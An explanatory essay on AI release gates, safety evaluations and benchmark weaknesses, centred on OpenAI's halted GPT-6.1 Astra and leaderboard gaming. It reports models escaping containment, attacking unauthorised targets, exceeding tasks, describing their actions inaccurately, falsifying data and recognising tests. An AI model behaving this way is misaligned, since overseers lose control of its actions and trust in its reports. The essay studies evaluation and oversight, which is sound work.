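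A model can do damage before its release, so OpenAI now sets conditions for internal use as well. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Another OpenAI model got into a database of Australia's health system. OpenAI has since required Astra models to pass blocking alignment tests and a period of restricted use before most staff can use them as coding agents. It paused any work that did not comply with the new safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release.

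OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes preparing structured safety documentation earlier, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, a written, evidence-backed argument about how much risk a system poses. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet make its own as rigorous. A safety case still relies on expert judgement, but because the reasoning is written down, critics can challenge individual steps.

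One case reported by OpenAI suggests that better scores at these gates can lead to better behaviour. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, the company paused its internal deployment and turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is the company's own account, and tests built from known failures may not help with new ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly treats fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and supplements them with monitoring and with audits that try to make the model misbehave.

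The first versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) also tied stronger safeguards to thresholds of dangerous ability. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model that had come close to its more advanced models in cybersecurity, according to the Chinese business reporter 吕 (2026) in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*. The company therefore gave it cybersecurity protections previously reserved for those models. Anthropic also conceded in its release notes that no set of evaluations reliably catches every failure, and that outside evaluation and safeguards during use are still necessary.

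### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Kanchwala notes that the newspaper did not name the evaluations. The model sometimes continued beyond its assigned task without permission, tried to use outside tools in unsafe ways, and described its actions inaccurately.

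Each of these faults makes the other more dangerous. A user can object and perhaps undo the damage if a model exceeds its instructions and reports this accurately, but may never find out if the model also misreports its actions.

The faults may also have been connected to the model's main improvement. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A persistent agent finishes more work, but it may also keep going when it should stop and ask. In a weighted total, the extra finished work could have offset the extra violations, but OpenAI did not allow this.

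The decision resembles a no-regression gate, since Jain compared the model with its predecessor. But her statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests an absolute limit, and the decision may have been a judgement based on both. The public reports don't include the number of prompts, the size of the declines or any margin, so outsiders can't tell whether the model narrowly missed a fixed limit or the company's leaders were just uncomfortable with it.

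It is also unclear how much of the model OpenAI abandoned. NPR calls the release delayed, while other outlets call it cancelled. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it works on the faults. OpenAI therefore stopped one version at the gate and sent it back for more post-training.

### Pass marks in law

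China has set numerical pass marks for chatbots. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, a set of basic security requirements for generative AI services. Under that document, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from inciting subversion to discrimination and leaking trade secrets. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The 2024 pass marks are as follows:

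| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded this document in November 2025.

The last two rows together guard against both unsafe answers and over-refusal. The 90% mark is weaker because a model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, whether those answers were mildly biased or dangerous. Chance matters less with a sample this size. A model whose true rate is 88% would pass about 3% of the time, and one at 92% would pass about 99% of the time. But the result also depends on the questions, which the provider assembles itself.

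The European Union and California regulate the developer's process instead. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to define in advance how much systemic risk they will accept, test their most capable models against that limit, and report to the EU's AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Neither the code nor the act specifies how many prompts to test or what pass rate a model must reach.

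In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet these two sets of rules. It covers models whose training computing power exceeds legal thresholds, whereas the company's separate Preparedness Framework does not depend on such thresholds. The difference matters because computing power is a poor guide to everyday faults, which a change to a system prompt alone can cause.

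A fixed pass mark is easy to enforce and to compare across companies, but it can become outdated or reward models for doing well on easy questions. If companies must instead set and justify their own limits, those limits can be updated as new risks appear, but a company may choose limits that it already meets.

### Objections to gates

Under a 4% limit, a candidate at 3.9% passes and one at 4.1% is blocked, though users would notice no difference between them and repeating the test might reverse the two results. There is no statistical reason to choose 4% over 3% or 5%, so critics can fairly call the number arbitrary.

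The usual view is that setting a limit early matters more than getting it exactly right. A developer who sets the limit after seeing the score can always choose one that the model passes. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) advised companies to specify risk thresholds in advance and to be prepared to pause if the promised safeguards were not in place. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which draws on practice in aviation and nuclear power, recommends setting thresholds before the final training run. A company also has less to lose by setting a strict limit at that stage, before it has spent the money on training and announced a release date.

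A developer can sometimes derive a limit from the amount of harm it is willing to accept. If it would tolerate ten cases of a fault in 50 million responses a month, the limit is 1 in 5 million. But by the rule of three, the developer would need about 15 million representative responses without a failure to show that a candidate meets this limit. For faults this rare, developers have to rely on deliberately hard tests, whose scores have no fixed relation to harm in everyday use. Absolute limits on such tests are therefore largely arbitrary. A no-regression gate is easier to defend on these tests because it only requires the candidate to do as well as a model whose record in real use is already known.

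Jackson's more serious objection is that no private company should decide whether its own model is safe enough to release. The best model on the market is worth a great deal of money, and some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI behaves responsibly, a competitor that is behind has a strong incentive to release a model that OpenAI would hold back. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but considers it reckless to depend on companies continuing to make such decisions.

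OpenAI blocked a model shortly before its annual developer conference, even though doing so hurt the company, which shows that its release gates can work when it wants them to. This one case is weak evidence of how reliable the gates are, because outsiders hear about the models a company blocks or releases but seldom about the test results it explained away.

There is also evidence that a developer's choice of tests matters. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published its own simulations with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released 25 days earlier. Jackson reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. In OpenAI's tests, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its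 authorised scope. Both results may be correct, because the tests covered different situations and GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. The institute still found the behaviour concerning, because the model also attacked targets that it had itself described as real. Under a no-regression gate that included these simulations, the results would have counted against the release.

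Outside assessors would reduce this problem if they could choose their own tests and see the company's. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Access matters because the most informative evidence is often confidential. But even with full access, assessors can only advise unless the company or the law lets them block a release.

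Delay, the third common complaint, hurts users as well as developers. While a candidate waits, people go without its improvements and keep using the current model, with its faults. Safeguards have already slowed development at OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents these safeguards as guiding the pace of the company's work. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again.

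How much harm a delay does depends on which model people use in the meantime. If OpenAI had blocked GPT-6 Astra for trying to get around barriers in 19% of runs, its customers would have stayed with GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 64%. In simulated office work with the default instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harmful outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks in 8.0% of tasks, compared with 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. A strict absolute limit would have kept the model that did worse on these measures in use, though it would also have kept a model with Critical hacking ability off the market.

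Blocking GPT-6.1 Astra did much less harm to users' safety, because the model they kept had done better on both evaluations. They had to wait for GPT-6.1 Astra's improvements in unassisted work, but not for long, since OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra on the market in November.

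## How repeated use weakens a test

Once a test can block a release, the people who build the model have a reason to raise its score. Some ways of doing this make the model better, while others only make the test less informative. Four things can happen to a test that developers use again and again:

| Process | What happens | Does real behaviour improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Test questions get into the training data | Usually only on those questions |
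| Training towards the test | The developer trains the model on similar tasks | Yes, if the training carries over to other inputs |
| Selection | The developer scores many versions and keeps the best | Only as far as the versions really differ |
| Saturation | Scores become so high that the test can't separate good models | Often, but the test can no longer measure it |

The effect of contamination is easy to calculate. If a model saw a share c of the questions in training and answers all of those correctly, its measured score is

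c + (1 − c) · s

where s is its score on questions it has not seen. A candidate that would score 60% on new questions scores 64% if a tenth of the test leaked. It then appears to beat a current model that scores 62% without any leak.

The effect of training towards a test is harder to judge, because practice can teach a general skill. For example, Pyatkin and colleagues trained a small model with checking programs, and it also did better on unfamiliar kinds of instruction, so part of its improvement was real.

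### The best of 20 equally good versions

Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a candidate model, each with a true score of 80. The test measures each version with a standard error of 1 point, so most scores fall between 78 and 82. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 81.9 on average, although no version is better than any other. This inflation grows slowly with the number of versions, from an average of 0.6 points for 2 versions to 1.5 for 10 and 2.5 for 100.

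A fresh test removes the inflation from the winner's score. On new questions of the same difficulty, the winner's expected score is 80, because luck on the old questions doesn't carry over. The developer then has to accept the new score, because running several fresh tests and reporting the best one would bring the inflation back.

Real versions usually differ in quality, so selection does some good. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same as the measurement error, the highest scorer of 20 will score about 2.6 points above the average version, and about half of that lead will be real. Testing every version on the same questions also helps, because an easy set then raises all the scores instead of favouring one version.

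Testing many versions of a model makes it more likely that one will pass a release test by chance. A version that fails on 5% of inputs has about an 8% chance of meeting a 4% failure limit on a test of 1,000 prompts. If the developer tries 20 such versions and their errors are independent, at least one will pass about 80% of the time.

### Leaderboards built on votes

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place on Chatbot Arena. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that Meta had optimised this version for conversation and that it was not the one available to the public. LMArena, which ran the site, published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers in these comparisons were long and heavily formatted, with frequent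 emoticons. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model for human preference.

LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta defended itself by saying that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that the customised version's name included the word "Experimental". Meta denied artificially boosting its results, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" them, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

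The experimental model's rating was misleading because people could only use a different model. More votes would not have corrected the rating, because voters did like the experimental model's answers.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's rules encouraged developers to select their best results. A developer could test many versions under false names and publish only one. They audited 243 models from 42 developers, using data on 2 million comparisons. In March 2025 alone, they found 27 private versions from Meta, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images.

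Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they tried the method themselves. They submitted one small model twice, without telling LMArena that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked in between.

LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who picks the best of many scores benefits from that noise. The copies' intervals extended about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10 points. At that precision, the highest score among 27 equally good versions would be about 20 points too high.

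The paper gives inconsistent estimates of the effect, with a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from only 10 in another. LMArena objects that these figures come from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation from the number of votes gives a similar figure, about 14, so LMArena's estimate is more credible for the effect of luck alone. An 11-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 51.6%, but it can move a model up several places where ratings are close together.

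LMArena also says that the inflation fades as new votes arrive after release. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. That is an improvement, but if the rating pools 3,000 old votes with 2,000 fresh ones, about three fifths of the inflation remains. Willison was disappointed that LMArena did not address the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best in its first public reply.

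Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score and limit private tests, for example to three at a time per developer. LMArena answers that any developer may submit as many versions as its capacity allows, and that helping developers find their best model is good. Both can be right, because publishing every score would still let a developer find its best model and would also let everyone else see how many attempts that took.

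Private tests also give developers the voters' prompts. New users write new prompts every day, which should make contamination difficult, but 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
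|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to 500 difficult prompts from the site, and MMLU tests general knowledge. The researchers read the result as a sign of overfitting. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has no human voters and so can't show what would happen on the live site. The MMLU scores are also weak evidence of overfitting, since practice on chat prompts could make a model better at chat without teaching it more facts.

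A developer can also use a system prompt, with no further training, to add features that judges favor. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, estimated how much judges value each of 29 properties, such as length, friendliness and freedom from severe errors. They then prompted models to display the three properties that a given judge favored most for that kind of request. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 81.9%. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it rose by less than one percentage point.

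The same trick was much less effective on people, raising win rates with human judges by 0 to 3.75 percentage points across four models. The judges were two of the researchers, who saw only 80 requests, so 3.75 points amounts to three requests and could be chance. The experiment shows that a weak automatic judge is easy to exploit, but it gives little evidence of how far a developer could raise a score from human voters.

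### The figures that changed during the GPT-6 Astra launch

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, withdrew the announcement, and republished it the same afternoon with different numbers. Forlini compared archived copies of the page:

| Figure | First version | Later that day | Next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
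| Hard mathematics, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Hard mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score stayed at 97.6%, so the changes briefly widened its lead. Other changes instead raised two Anthropic models' scores on a health test by between one and two points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI later considered undoing the cybersecurity change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

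OpenAI said that most evaluations "have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because these settings are still shifting in the final days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score.

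A few points of noise can halve a hallucination rate of 4.2% but barely change a score of 97%. The two hallucination rates fell and rose together, which suggests a change in the set-up rather than chance variation in each run. The ratio between them also changed, from 2.9 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for GPT-6 Astra in the first version to 4.7 times in the second.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complained that the system card gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omits the number of items, which is needed to judge whether a change could be due to chance. A change from 4.2% to 2% would be at the edge of what chance produces with 500 responses, but far beyond it with 5,000. The archived pages don't prove that OpenAI chose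 the favorable runs, and the hallucination rates did return to their original values. But the announcement included the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", and taking the maximum over several settings inflates a score just as taking the best of several versions does.

The software around a model, its *harness*, can matter even more. It controls which tools the model can use and what the model keeps in memory. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. The improvement is real for anyone who uses the model with OpenAI's harness. However, many reports compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was measured with the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

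### When every good model scores the same

A test can also become less useful because models have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes three tests as saturated, with scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100%. Such a test can no longer show which of two strong models is better, or whether the next model has improved.

A test can saturate well below 100%. If some of its questions are ambiguous or its graders disagree, no model can get full marks. OpenAI thinks the main HealthBench test is approaching such a *noise ceiling*. Five of the company's models score between 55.8 and 58.3 on it, but between 51.8 and 64.7 on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI recommends the professional version for measuring further progress, and has found that gains on it predict gains on other, unseen tests much better than gains on the main test do.

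Developers usually retire a saturated test and write a harder one. OpenAI dropped two older tests of hidden instructions because they were saturated. An old test can still reveal when a later model gets worse, so a developer can keep running it for that purpose without using it to rank models, much as OpenAI still checks new models against attacks it found in earlier rounds.

The failures that remain on a saturated safety test can still be harmful. Suppose one model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and another on 1 in 2,000. Both will score about 99.9% on a test of 1,000 prompts, though the first fails twice as often. Telling them apart reliably would take about 47,000 prompts per model.

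### New questions, new attackers and outside testers

Keeping the questions secret protects a test from contamination, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every question sent to it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can also overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on a leaderboard, which a developer can learn without seeing the exact questions. Secrecy doesn't prevent selection, because a developer needs only the scores to choose the best version. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair.

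Writing the test after training ends is a stronger safeguard. OpenAI did this for two tests of whether GPT-6 Astra respects restrictions, so the model could not have been trained on them. If OpenAI uses the results to train its next model, however, it will need a new test for that model.

Another of OpenAI's tests shows how a developer can check whether training carries over to situations it wasn't designed to match. OpenAI's models had been working on difficult hacking exercises when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company built a test from the hardest such exercises and added an easier target that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks, but had not built training tasks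 to match this test.

That is good evidence of a general improvement, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test contains only two kinds of planted target. GPT-6 Astra also often reasoned about whether the exercise was deliberately impossible. OpenAI says that when a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, the test can be treated much like a contaminated one, so even a new test loses some of its value if the model recognises it as a test.

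For attacks on a model's safeguards, the equivalent of a new question is an attacker that wasn't used in training. Only half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed sets of attacks come from such an attacker, so a combined score can hide a weakness in that half. GPT-6 Astra's 98.2% refusal rate on one set, for example, could mean that it refused every attack from the familiar attacker but only 96.4% of those from the new one. OpenAI's multi-turn tests avoid this problem because all their attackers are new to the model and, according to OpenAI, quite different from those used in training. But OpenAI built both groups of attackers, so they may miss the same weaknesses.

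Outside evaluators are less likely to miss the same problems as the developer. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A developer whose test happened to use the clearer wording might have missed the problem.

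Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in about half of the samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model being aligned.
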